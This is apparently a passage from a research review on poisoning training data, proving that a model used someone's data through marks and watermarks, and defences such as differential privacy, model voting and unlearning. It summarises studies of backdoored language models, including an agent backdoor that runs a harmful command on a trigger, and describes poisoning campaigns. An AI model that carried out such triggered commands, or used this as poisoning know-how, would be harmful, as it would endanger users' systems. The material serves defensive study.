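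Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous planted behaviour: running a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that carry out commands on a user's computer. The poisoned pretraining documents read like ordinary prose, and the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on normal tasks.

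In their smallest test, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues, but their documents were much shorter and totaled about 500,000 tokens. The study of website comments also trained models to prefer one of two rival companies, and its lowest dose for the largest model was about 520,000 tokens. The three experiments can therefore be compared at roughly the same amount of poisoned text.

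| | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 13 billion parameters | Worked at every size; no test after fine-tuning |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preference for one company, without a trigger | 520,000 | 1.3 billion parameters | Preference up 11 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2 points after |
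| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 500,000 | 4 billion parameters | After fine-tuning, worked on 1.4% of prompts in at least one of 32 attempts |

Half a million tokens were enough to make a model break down when the trigger appeared, but they had little lasting effect on its preferences or actions. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, 200 times as much, the models with 4 billion parameters ran the command on 10.5% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. The figure was 92.7% with another trigger, an ordinary kind of text that can occur in a user's own request. Each behaviour may require a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, but that number isn't 250 for all of them.

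The evidence on model size is contradictory. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, and it also rose with size in all their other configurations. In the study of website comments, by contrast, fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 1.3 billion. The studies differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the fine-tuning data, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. Both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now end pretraining with a phase of selected, high-quality text, and that nobody knows how well poison survives it.

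### Campaigns to poison models

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty text. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that this text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers promise a "practically endless stream" of it and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. These are all the organisers' own claims. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and says it is an open question how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the code.

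The 250-document result gives such a campaign little support, because its aim is different. Souly and colleagues taught models to respond to a rare string and left their other behaviour intact, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage of this kind as the relative increase Δ in a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that it approximately follows a power law,

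Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If the damage depended smoothly on the share, a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

Halder and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so their runs don't separate the effect of the poison's share from that of its absolute amount. They also used larger shares than the backdoor studies. But their curve has no threshold at which a little poison suddenly does great harm. With a = 1, reducing the share from 1% to 0.00016% would reduce the damage about 6,000-fold. A campaign against models in general would therefore probably have to supply a substantial part of their training data.

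Other groups spread false statements instead of faulty code. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community, r/poison, that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. It reports that such groups once got the AI search summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such a summary usually draws on web pages that the search engine has just retrieved, so a false post can change it even if no model has trained on the post.

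## How can a data owner show that a model was trained on her data?

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so an owner who suspects that they used hers usually has to look for evidence in the model. If a chatbot repeats a sentence from her website, that alone doesn't show that it learned the sentence during training, because it may have just retrieved the page. An image classifier reveals even less, because it outputs only classes and probabilities. The owner has a much better chance of finding evidence if she marked her data before publishing it.

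*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) marks images with a pattern tied to their class, which helps the classifier a little and so leaves a usable trace in the trained model. According to the paper, an ordinary invisible watermark, of the kind that identifies copies of a picture, leaves no such trace because training ignores patterns that don't help with the task. The method's name comes from the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

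### A secret direction for every class

The last layer of an image classifier has a list of weights wᵢ for each class i. To score class i for an image x, it multiplies each weight by the matching number in f(x), the image's d features, and adds up the products. This score is written wᵢ · f(x).

The owner draws a random vector uᵢ of length 1 for each class and keeps it secret. This vector has d numbers, like the features, so it defines a direction in which the features of an image can move. She then uses a feature extractor of her own to alter each image x that she wants to mark. She looks for a new image x̃ that minimises

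−(f(x̃) − f(x)) · uᵢ + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖

and allows no pixel value to change by more than a fixed bound. The first term is low when the features have moved in the secret direction. The other two, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂, keep the pixels and the features close to the originals. Feature collision uses a similar search, but there the poisoner moves the features towards those of one particular image. Here the direction is random, and the labels stay correct.

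Sablayrolles and colleagues kept the distortion so small that a typical pixel value changed by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also minimised the average of this loss over many crops, because trainers crop images at random.

Ordinary training then transfers the mark to the weights. When a training step uses an image of class i, it adds a multiple of that image's features to wᵢ. The features of the marked images vary in many ways, but they all contain a small component in the direction uᵢ, which accumulates in wᵢ over thousands of steps. This component remains small compared with what the classifier learns about the class, so the mark reduces accuracy very little. In a simplified version of the experiment, the researchers added the mark directly to the features and retrained only the last layer. Even with half of the images marked, the weights still pointed largely in their usual direction.

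### From the weights to a p-value

To test a suspect model, the owner calculates the cosine of the angle between uᵢ and wᵢ. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model didn't train on her marked images, uᵢ is simply a random direction that has nothing to do with wᵢ. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Their cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, and its square follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d − 1)/2. The p-value of an observed cosine τ above zero is therefore

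p = ½ × [1 − I(τ²; ½, (d − 1)/2)]

where I is the share of that beta distribution that lies below τ². (The paper prints I alone, which is the probability of a cosine between −τ and τ.)

Suppose the features have 512 dimensions, as in ResNet-18, and the cosine for one class is 0.1. Its standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so the cosine is about 2.3 standard deviations above zero. The formula gives p ≈ 0.012, which is suggestive but hardly enough to support an accusation.

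A classifier has many classes, however, and the owner drew a separate direction for each. Fisher's method combines the p-values of k independent tests into

Z = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

For a model that didn't train on marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If ten classes each have a cosine of 0.1, and so a p-value of 0.0118, then Z = −2 × 10 × ln 0.0118, or about 88.8. A chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom exceeds this value with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the ten p-values would exaggerate the evidence, because each additional p-value below 1 makes the product smaller. Ten unremarkable p-values of 0.5 have a product of about 0.001, but Fisher's method combines them into 0.84.

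So far, the suspect model and the owner have used the same feature extractor. A trainer who starts from random parameters ends up with a different one. What the owner's network represents in position 17 of its list may be in position 301 of the other, or spread over several positions. She therefore runs a set of unmarked images through both networks and finds the matrix M that best translates one list into the other:

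choose M to minimise the average of ‖f₀(x) − M f₁(x)‖²

where f₀ is her feature extractor and f₁ is the suspect's. With this translation, she can express the suspect's weights in the coordinates of her own network and compare them with her secret directions. A poor translation can hide a mark, but it can't produce one by accident, because she drew the directions independently of both networks and of M.

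### How little data is enough

Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the full dataset. The test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁴. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the usual figure, which is about as much as it varies between runs. With 2% marked, the p-value fell to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. As a check, they tested two public models that hadn't trained on marked data, and got unremarkable p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

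These results depended on random cropping. When the researchers trained only on the centre of each image, the p-value with 1% of the images marked was 0.22, too high to show that the model had trained on marked data. They suggest that the crops of an image vary but all push the network's weights in the same secret direction. By contrast, random cropping weakened the poisons of Geiping and colleagues unless they allowed for it.

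The mark also carried over to other architectures. When 1% of the training images were marked using a ResNet-18, the p-values were about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50, 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a DenseNet-121 and 0.007 for a VGG-16. Images were harder to trace when they were unlike those the owner's network had trained on. When the researchers used a network trained on ImageNet to mark photographs from Places205, a collection of scenes, they had to mark 10% of them to get a p-value below 0.001.

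The main practical limitation is that the test needs the suspect model's weights, which companies often keep secret. An owner who can see only the model's outputs can compare its loss on marked and unmarked images, but this worked only when about 20% of the training data carried marks. She can also train a copy on the model's output probabilities and examine the copy's weights. That gave a p-value below 0.001 with 2% of the data marked, but it takes a lot of queries and computation.

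Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, object that radioactive data assumes the owner controls the whole training set and knows its labels, because the secret direction depends on the class. That is realistic for an organisation that publishes a labelled dataset, but not for a photographer whose pictures end up among billions of others.

### Publishing one version at random

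Contrastive marking, a design by the three researchers who also wrote *Mendata*, needs no labels. For each image x, the owner computes a small change δ and makes two versions, x + δ and x − δ. The versions look alike, but she chooses δ to make them as different as possible for a network. She tosses a coin to decide which version to publish and keeps the other secret.

Later, she gives both versions to a suspect model and uses its outputs to score each one with membership inference, a family of techniques that estimate whether a particular example was in a model's training set. A simple score is the loss, since models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. She then counts how often the published version looks more like training data than the secret one.

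If the model didn't train on her images, the published version wins with a probability of exactly ½, because she chose which version to publish by coin flip. This holds whatever the model's architecture, training data or other properties. If the model did train on her images, the published version wins more often. With 100 images, 59 wins give a p-value below 0.05. With 1,000 images, 527 wins are enough, so an owner with a lot of data can detect even a very slight preference.

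The data owner may want to stop querying as soon as the evidence is clear, since each query costs money and may draw attention. But if she recalculates an ordinary p-value after every query and stops when it first drops below 0.05, she will falsely accuse far more than 5% of innocent trainers. Huang and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which keeps the overall probability of a false detection below the chosen limit even if she stops early. A dissertation by Huang (2026), *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, covers such tests and also presents a tool for removing marks before training.

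Huang and colleagues tested the design on image classifiers and on larger general-purpose models, including Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image-text model CLIP. Some countermeasures, such as stopping training early, made detection harder but also made the models considerably worse.

An owner with few items can gather little evidence, because each item contributes only one coin toss. With ten files, the published version would have to win at least nine times to reach a p-value below 0.05. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for computer code. It makes 100 versions of each file, which differ in the name of one local variable. In one example, "inv" becomes "patch" throughout the file, and the program works as before. A separate language model supplies the 100 names, which are all about equally likely at that place in the code. The owner publishes one version at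 random.

An auditor then computes the suspect model's loss for each of the 100 names and notes the rank of the published one, where rank 1 means the lowest loss. If the model didn't train on the file, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, because the author chose the published name at random and that choice had no effect on the model's losses. Training on the published version tends to move the published name towards rank 1. The auditor adds up the ranks of all the marks in the repository (the software project's collection of files).

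Long files can carry more than one mark, and the average in the study was about three per file. Ten files with three marks each would contain 30 marks. For a model that didn't train on them, the ranks would add up to 30 × 50.5 = 1,515 on average, with a standard deviation of 158. A total below about 1,255, or an average rank below 42, would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Qu and colleagues marked 1% of the repositories in three collections of Python code and trained models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters on these collections. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, the test detected 92.4% of the marked repositories in their main comparison, but only 53.8% when each file had just two versions, as in the earlier design. The test detected 74% of repositories with ten files and all of those with 50 or more. The marks changed fewer than four tokens per 100 lines of code, and the trained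 model did about as well on a programming benchmark as one trained on unmarked code.

Variable names are a convenient place to hide a mark because changing them doesn't affect how the program runs. Hiding a mark this way is harder in a poem or a news report, where few words could be chosen at random from 100 alternatives and still satisfy the author.

### A secret prompt and a secret response

Contrastive marking works because a model retains something of the exact version of a text it trained on. Developers have reason to limit this, because models that memorise their training data may repeat it word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) therefore teaches a model something that appears nowhere in its training data. The owner draws a long random string of tokens as a secret prompt and a short one as a secret response. She publishes neither, but adds other texts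 to her data that make the model more likely to answer the prompt with the response.

She finds these texts with gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues used for poisoned images. She replaces their mislabelled target with the secret prompt and response.

Text makes the search harder. A pixel's red value can change from 120 to 121, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the owner can't use the gradient directly to choose a token. Bouaziz and colleagues instead give each position in the text a set of probabilities over all tokens. They feed the model the average of the numbers that represent the tokens, weighted by these probabilities. This average can change smoothly, so they can use the gradient to improve the probabilities. Finally, they draw actual tokens from the probabilities.

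For the test, the owner gives a suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether the first token of the response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. She then appends the correct token and checks the next one. Because she drew the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance of a hit is 20/49,136, or about 0.0004, for a model that didn't train on her data. Suppose she checks 20 response tokens in all. The probability of one or more hits by chance is about 0.8%, and the probability of three or more is

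(20 × 19 × 18)/(3 × 2 × 1) × 0.000407³ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

so a few hits are already strong evidence.

The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest, with four secret prompts and responses of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. They trained it on 10 billion tokens, and the added texts made up less than 0.005% of these, or fewer than 500,000 tokens, including many repetitions. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a similar amount of text, 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens.

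To test whether the model had merely learned which tokens of the prompt and response occur together, Bouaziz and colleagues filled other texts with such pairs. In the model with 360 million parameters, this gave p-values of 10⁻⁴ at best, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better than either method, but a trainer can then block the response by preventing the model from repeating training text.

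Bouaziz and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It isn't ready for most owners. To craft the texts, the researchers had to train their own language model, and they assumed that the owner knows which tokenizer the suspect model uses to divide text into tokens. The added texts are also gibberish, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. The researchers leave open whether the secret response would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

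### Traces of watermarked text

Some companies want to trace text that their own models wrote, because other developers often use it to fine-tune competing models. This costs less than paying people to write examples. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a watermark intended for a different purpose can reveal that a model was trained on such text.

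Several text watermarks influence which token a model chooses next. In the main one that Sander and colleagues tested, the software combines the previous two tokens with a secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list, and then raises the probability of the tokens on that list. Each pair of preceding tokens has its own green list, so readers don't notice the watermark. Someone with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text has about 25% of them and watermarked text has more, so companies can use the count to recognise machine-written text.

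A model that trains on watermarked text learns a slight preference for green tokens, but only after pairs of tokens that occurred in that text. The green lists for other pairs are unrelated, so the preference doesn't carry over to them. Counting green tokens in the model's ordinary output therefore reveals little. Sander and colleagues instead give the suspect model watermarked text and check at every position whether the token it predicts is on the green list.

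They score many predictions because the effect is weak. If a model hasn't trained on the watermarked text, each prediction has a 25% chance of being green. The expected number of green predictions out of 225,000 is then 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. An excess of about 880 would give a p-value of 10⁻⁵, even though it raises the green share only from 25% to 25.4%.

In the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on data that included questions and answers written by a watermarked version of Llama 2. If the data owner had kept the texts that the trainer used, watermarked text in 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the model's probabilities, and below 10⁻¹⁰ with access only to its written answers. If she didn't know which texts the trainer had used, she needed 5% with access to the probabilities, or 10% with only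 the answers, to get below 10⁻⁵. Testing a model through its written answers took roughly 10,000 questions.

The trace was stronger when the model fitted its fine-tuning data more closely, for example after more passes through the data. Further fine-tuning on other text weakened it. The language of the test also matters, because texts in different languages share few pairs of tokens. All of these tests used fine-tuning datasets, which are small, and the same amount of watermarked text would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. To use the method, a human author would have to let a watermarking model rewrite her work.

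### Why the random choice counts as evidence

A data owner can't judge a positive result without knowing how often the test would flag a model that didn't train on her data. This rate is hard to measure for unmarked data. Suppose a novelist notices that a language model has an unusually low loss on her book. The model may have trained on the book, but her prose may also be easier to predict than other authors' prose, or the training data may have included reviews that quote her at length. To tell these explanations apart, she would need the same model trained on the same data without her book, but nobody has such a model.

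Researchers who test membership inference on their own models know which examples they trained on, so they can choose a threshold that gives the false-positive rate they want. Qu and colleagues point out that an auditor of somebody else's model lacks this knowledge and can't set the threshold in the same way. Even when the threshold was set with this knowledge, the best membership-inference method in their comparison detected only 18.7% of the repositories at a false-positive rate of 5%. For images, Chen and Pattabiraman tested a leading method that trains 128 extra models for comparison in *Anonymity Unveiled* (2025). It recognised 27% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

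A random mark gives the owner the comparison that the novelist lacks. The unpublished version of an image is just as typical of her work, as easy to predict and as likely to resemble other people's pictures as the published one. Only the coin toss decided which to publish. If a model consistently favours the published versions, the only explanations are chance and training, and the probability that chance would produce this result is known. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

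Adding a pattern to the data isn't enough by itself. Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried using a backdoor to trace images, blending a fixed noise pattern into the pictures of one class. The trained model was more confident on images with the pattern about 90% of the time. But other random noise had the same effect, so the response didn't show that the model had trained on their pattern.

A random mark can still produce false alarms if the test treats repeated observations as independent. Sander and colleagues gave watermarked questions to a model that had never trained on watermarked text, then scored its answers. The average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ because the answers repeated phrases from the questions, and those phrases contained many green tokens. When the researchers left out these repetitions and scored each combination of tokens only once, the average p-value rose to 0.42, close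 to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

Chen and Pattabiraman found a similar error in an earlier method for marking personal photographs. Its developers had used one procedure to test marks that were in the training data and a different one for marks that weren't. The developers reported a false-positive rate of 0%, but Chen and Pattabiraman's analysis put it above 30%.

Chen and Pattabiraman's own tool, MembershipTracker, has no guaranteed false-positive rate either. It is meant for people who can't train models or influence labels. A user adds an unusual visual feature and computer-generated noise to a small set of images, so that a model will memorise them strongly. She then tests the whole set together, because several strongly memorised images are better evidence than one. To decide how low the loss has to be, she compares her images with others that the trainer presumably didn't use.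 On average, the tool detected every marked set without any false positives, and the results have since been reproduced from the released code. But a series of tests without false positives is weaker evidence than a calculated limit on the false-positive rate, because a method with a low error rate could produce the same result by luck.

A calculated limit on the chance of a false alarm holds only if the owner made her random choice before she published the data and can prove it. Someone who has seen a model's weights could easily construct a "secret" direction that matches them. The owner could show that she did not do this by depositing her marks with a third party before publication. She also has to report all her tests, because each additional model she tests is another chance of a false alarm.

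Qu and colleagues compare their results with DNA matches, which courts accept even though they aren't certain, and note that American civil courts require only a likelihood above 50%. This comparison needs care because a p-value isn't the probability that the trainer is innocent. Suppose one in 100 suspect models was trained on an owner's code, and a test detects 92% of these and falsely flags 5% of the others. Of 10,000 models, the test would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag 495, so a positive result would be right only 16% of the time. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the test would wrongly flag about one model, and a positive result would be right 99% of the time. An owner who has no other grounds for suspicion therefore needs a test with a false-positive rate far below 5%.

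Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 27 papers on tracing datasets and found that nearly all dealt with images. They call for more work on formal guarantees, which they consider critical in legal contexts. Even a perfect guarantee would show only whether the model trained on the marked data. It wouldn't show whether the use was unlawful or where the trainer got the data, since copies may circulate on other sites.

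### Access and the amount of marked data

The methods differ most in what the owner needs to see of the suspect model. The shares in the table are based on different kinds of data and different standards of proof, so they only roughly indicate how much data an owner has to mark.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Marked share of the training data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Weights | 1% of images | Calculated |
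| Radioactive data, loss only | Loss on chosen images | About 20% of images | Not calculated |
| Two versions of each item | Outputs, such as class probabilities | 1–10% of the dataset, according to Chen and Pattabiraman | Calculated limit |
| 100 versions of each code file | Probabilities of the candidate names | One repository, often with only 10 to 50 files | Calculated limit |
| MembershipTracker | Outputs for chosen images | 0.005–0.1% of images | Measured |
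| Secret prompt and response | The 20 most probable next tokens | Less than 0.005% of tokens | Calculated |
| Watermarked text | Probabilities, or only written answers | 5% or 10% of fine-tuning data | Calculated |

An owner can run any of these tests on a model whose weights are public, but far fewer on a commercial chatbot, because users see only the text it writes and at most the probabilities of a few tokens. When Bouaziz and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's programming interface provided the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which is just enough for their test. Ranking 100 variable names requires more probabilities than that. Qu and colleagues expect that a court could order a company to disclose them in a copyright case, and estimate that testing a large repository of 4 million tokens would then cost less than $120.

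The small shares in the table can also be misleading for a single owner. If a model trains on a trillion tokens, 0.005% is 50 million tokens, far more than most authors will ever write. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. The same may be true of marks, but Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test this, and they trained each poisoned model on at most 10 billion tokens. For code, Qu and colleagues test each repository separately, so the result doesn't depend on how many other repositories carry marks. They trained their models for only two passes through the data, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

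## What can be done at the level of the model, and what does it cost?

A trainer can leave poisoned data as it is and defend the model instead, either by training in a way that limits the effect of a few examples or by looking for a hidden property in the finished model and trying to remove it. Training-time defences have an advantage against clean-label poison because some of them work even if nobody can recognise the poisoned images. Some also come with a mathematical guarantee.

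### Adding noise to the gradients

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop models from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It does this by limiting how much a model depends on any single record, which also limits how much a single poisoned record can change the model.

In the usual version of differentially private training, the trainer computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a set limit. The trainer then averages the gradients in the batch and adds random noise. If a batch has 100 examples, the limit is 1, and one poisoned example has a gradient of length 20, the limit reduces that example's effect on the average from 0.2 to 0.01, which the noise can easily hide.

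A training method is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(training on D gives a model in S)

Suppose that 2% of training runs on clean data produce a model that gives the poisoner's target the wrong label. If ε is 0.1, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.2%, and ten can raise it to at most 5.4%, which is 2% multiplied by exp(10 × 0.1). With 50 examples the calculated limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and Huang and colleagues used 500 in their attacks on CIFAR-10. The limit describes the worst case, so the noise may stop more poison in practice. A smaller ε would cover more poisoned examples, but it requires more noise, which also hides what the model is supposed to learn. Huang and colleagues note that training-time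 defences in general often reduce accuracy.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

A trainer can also ignore suspicious examples during training. According to Huang and colleagues, most methods that give such examples less weight work only against dirty-label backdoors and some simple clean-label ones. EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), is meant to be more general.

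A gradient-matching poison may look like a frog, but its gradient has to resemble that of a mislabelled airplane, so the gradient may differ from those of other frogs. EPIC groups examples with similar gradients and picks a representative for each group. It drops any representative that is alone in its group, and repeats the process several times during training. Comparing full gradients would take too long, so EPIC estimates the differences from the network's last layer.

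EPIC doesn't need a clean model to start from. It also guarantees that the model learns about as well as it would have on all the data, because removing only scattered outliers keeps the gradient of the remaining examples close to that of the full dataset. The guarantee doesn't limit how many poisons remain. Poisons with very similar gradients could form their own group and stay in, while a harmless but unusual photograph might be removed.

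### Letting many models vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain a guarantee against the poison itself. They divide the training set into k parts and train a separate model on each. All k models vote on how to classify a picture, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed calculation on an image's pixel values determines which part it goes into, so adding an image changes only one part. The researchers also fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so an unchanged part always produces the same model.

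Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture. 600 choose "airplane", 300 choose "frog", and the other 100 are spread over other classes. One added image can change only one model. In the worst case, that model switches from airplane to frog, and the lead of 300 votes shrinks by two. After 149 added images the vote is 451 to 449, so the answer is still "airplane". After 150 it could be 450 to 450, and the rule for breaking ties might favour the frog. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

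(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

It doesn't matter what the 149 images contain or how much the attacker knows about the defence. An altered image counts twice, however, because altering it can remove the original from one part and add the new version to another, so the same vote tolerates only 74 altered images.

The trainer doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. She counts the votes of models trained on data that may already contain poison, and she learns that the answer would have been the same if any 149 of the examples had been left out. She doesn't learn whether the answer is correct. The guarantee applies to one picture at a time and is weak when the vote is close. It covers only the answer, so an owner might still find her mark in the weights of the individual models.

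### What the guarantee costs

Each model trains on only its own part of the data, so individual models get weaker as more are used. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed while at least half of the test images were still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Training set | Models | Accuracy | Images tolerated | Training time on one processor |
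|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 44.52% | Not applicable | 5 hours |

Voting works well for digits because a model can learn a lot about them from a few dozen examples. But on CIFAR-10, each of the 1,000 models learned from about 50 images and was right only 23% of the time, so a vote of 600 to 300 for the correct answer would be unusual. Undefended models in Huang and colleagues' experiments reached about 92% on CIFAR-10, though with a different set-up.

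Huang and colleagues altered 500 images per attack, which counts as 1,000 changes. To guarantee that an attack of this size could not change an answer, a trainer would need about 2,000 models that all agreed, each trained on only 25 images.

If an attacker can change only the labels, the defence loses much less accuracy, because all the models can share features learned from the full set of images. Levine and Feizi reached 89% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, with half of the images safe against 392 false labels. But this version assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against clean-label poisoning.

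Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting on a much larger collection, 1.28 million ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. A single model classified 52.5% of test images correctly. With three voting models, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and even if all three agree, the guarantee covers only one added image. With 16 models, accuracy was 18.3%. The loss was smaller on an easier task, where the correct class only had to be among a model's top 100 of 1,000. A single model scored 97.0% on this task, and three voting models scored 92.7%.

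Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, so training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. But every later prediction takes longer with 16 models. Classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the single model.

Voting can also give more protection than it guarantees. Wang and Feizi used 32 mislabelled images to plant a backdoor triggered by a large black square. The backdoor worked on 70% of triggered pictures with a single model and on 23% with 16 models. With 128 poisoned images, the rates were 95% and 84%. When the trigger was a single black pixel, which is harder to learn, a backdoor planted with 1,281 images worked on 67% of triggered pictures with one model and on less than 1% with 16. Each of the 16 models was trained on only about 80 of those images, apparently too few to learn the trigger, even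 though they made up the same share of its training data as the full set did for the single model.

Voting might help language models in the same way. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so dividing 250 among three models, about 83 per model, might have stopped it. This is speculative, and the attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents. The developer would have to train three language models, each on a third of the text, and run all three.

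Later methods improve the guarantee somewhat. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), lets each example contribute to several models in a planned way. However, a large improvement may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is true, better guarantees will have to come mostly from models that need less data.

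Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the training images, can give a far weaker guarantee. Levine and Feizi report that one version, tested on 13,007 images of digits, tolerated changes equivalent to at most two pixels in the entire training set.

### Fine-tuning the finished model again

A trainer who discovers the poisoning after training, or who downloaded a model that someone else trained, has to work with the finished parameters. The easiest thing to try is further training on data she trusts. In the experiments on poisoned pretraining, this removed some planted behaviours from language models but left others in place.

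Sander and colleagues tested it on the traces of watermarked text. They fine-tuned a Llama model on data of which 10% came from a watermarked model, then fine-tuned it a second time with the same settings on text written by people. The tester could see the model's probabilities but didn't know which watermarked texts it had trained on. Before the second fine-tuning, the average p-value was 10⁻¹⁵, and afterwards it was 10⁻⁸. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

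The p-value rose ten-million-fold, so the evidence was much weaker. But the trace was still easy to detect, because a model that had never trained on watermarked text would produce such a result only about once in 100 million tests. A fainter trace might well have disappeared, such as the one left by 5% watermarked data, where the initial p-value was only around 10⁻⁵. Sander and colleagues tried just one second dataset. They suggest that rephrasing the watermarked text or training with differential privacy might also weaken the trace.

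### Unlearning known poison

If the trainer knows which examples were poisoned, she can delete them and train a new model from scratch. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model. Researchers developed many unlearning methods to protect the privacy of people who want their data removed from a model, and have often suggested them as a remedy for poisoning too.

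Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this suggestion under favourable conditions. They trained models on poisoned data, gave each of seven unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples, and measured how much of the poison's effect remained. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. One model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the other was GPT-2, an older language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In most tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the training data.

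They planted targeted attacks in both models. For the images they used gradient matching, and for the reviews they changed the labels of all 355 training examples that mentioned "Disney". None of the seven methods fully removed the attack from either model. Some, such as continued training on the clean examples, preserved accuracy but had little or no effect on the attack. Gradient ascent, which deliberately raises the model's loss on the poisoned examples, partly removed the attack from the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over 10%.

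In another test, they added random noise ξ to some training images and checked whether the model still depended on it. This noise resembles an owner's mark: it doesn't make the model misbehave, but whoever knows it can look for its trace. For each image, they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖)

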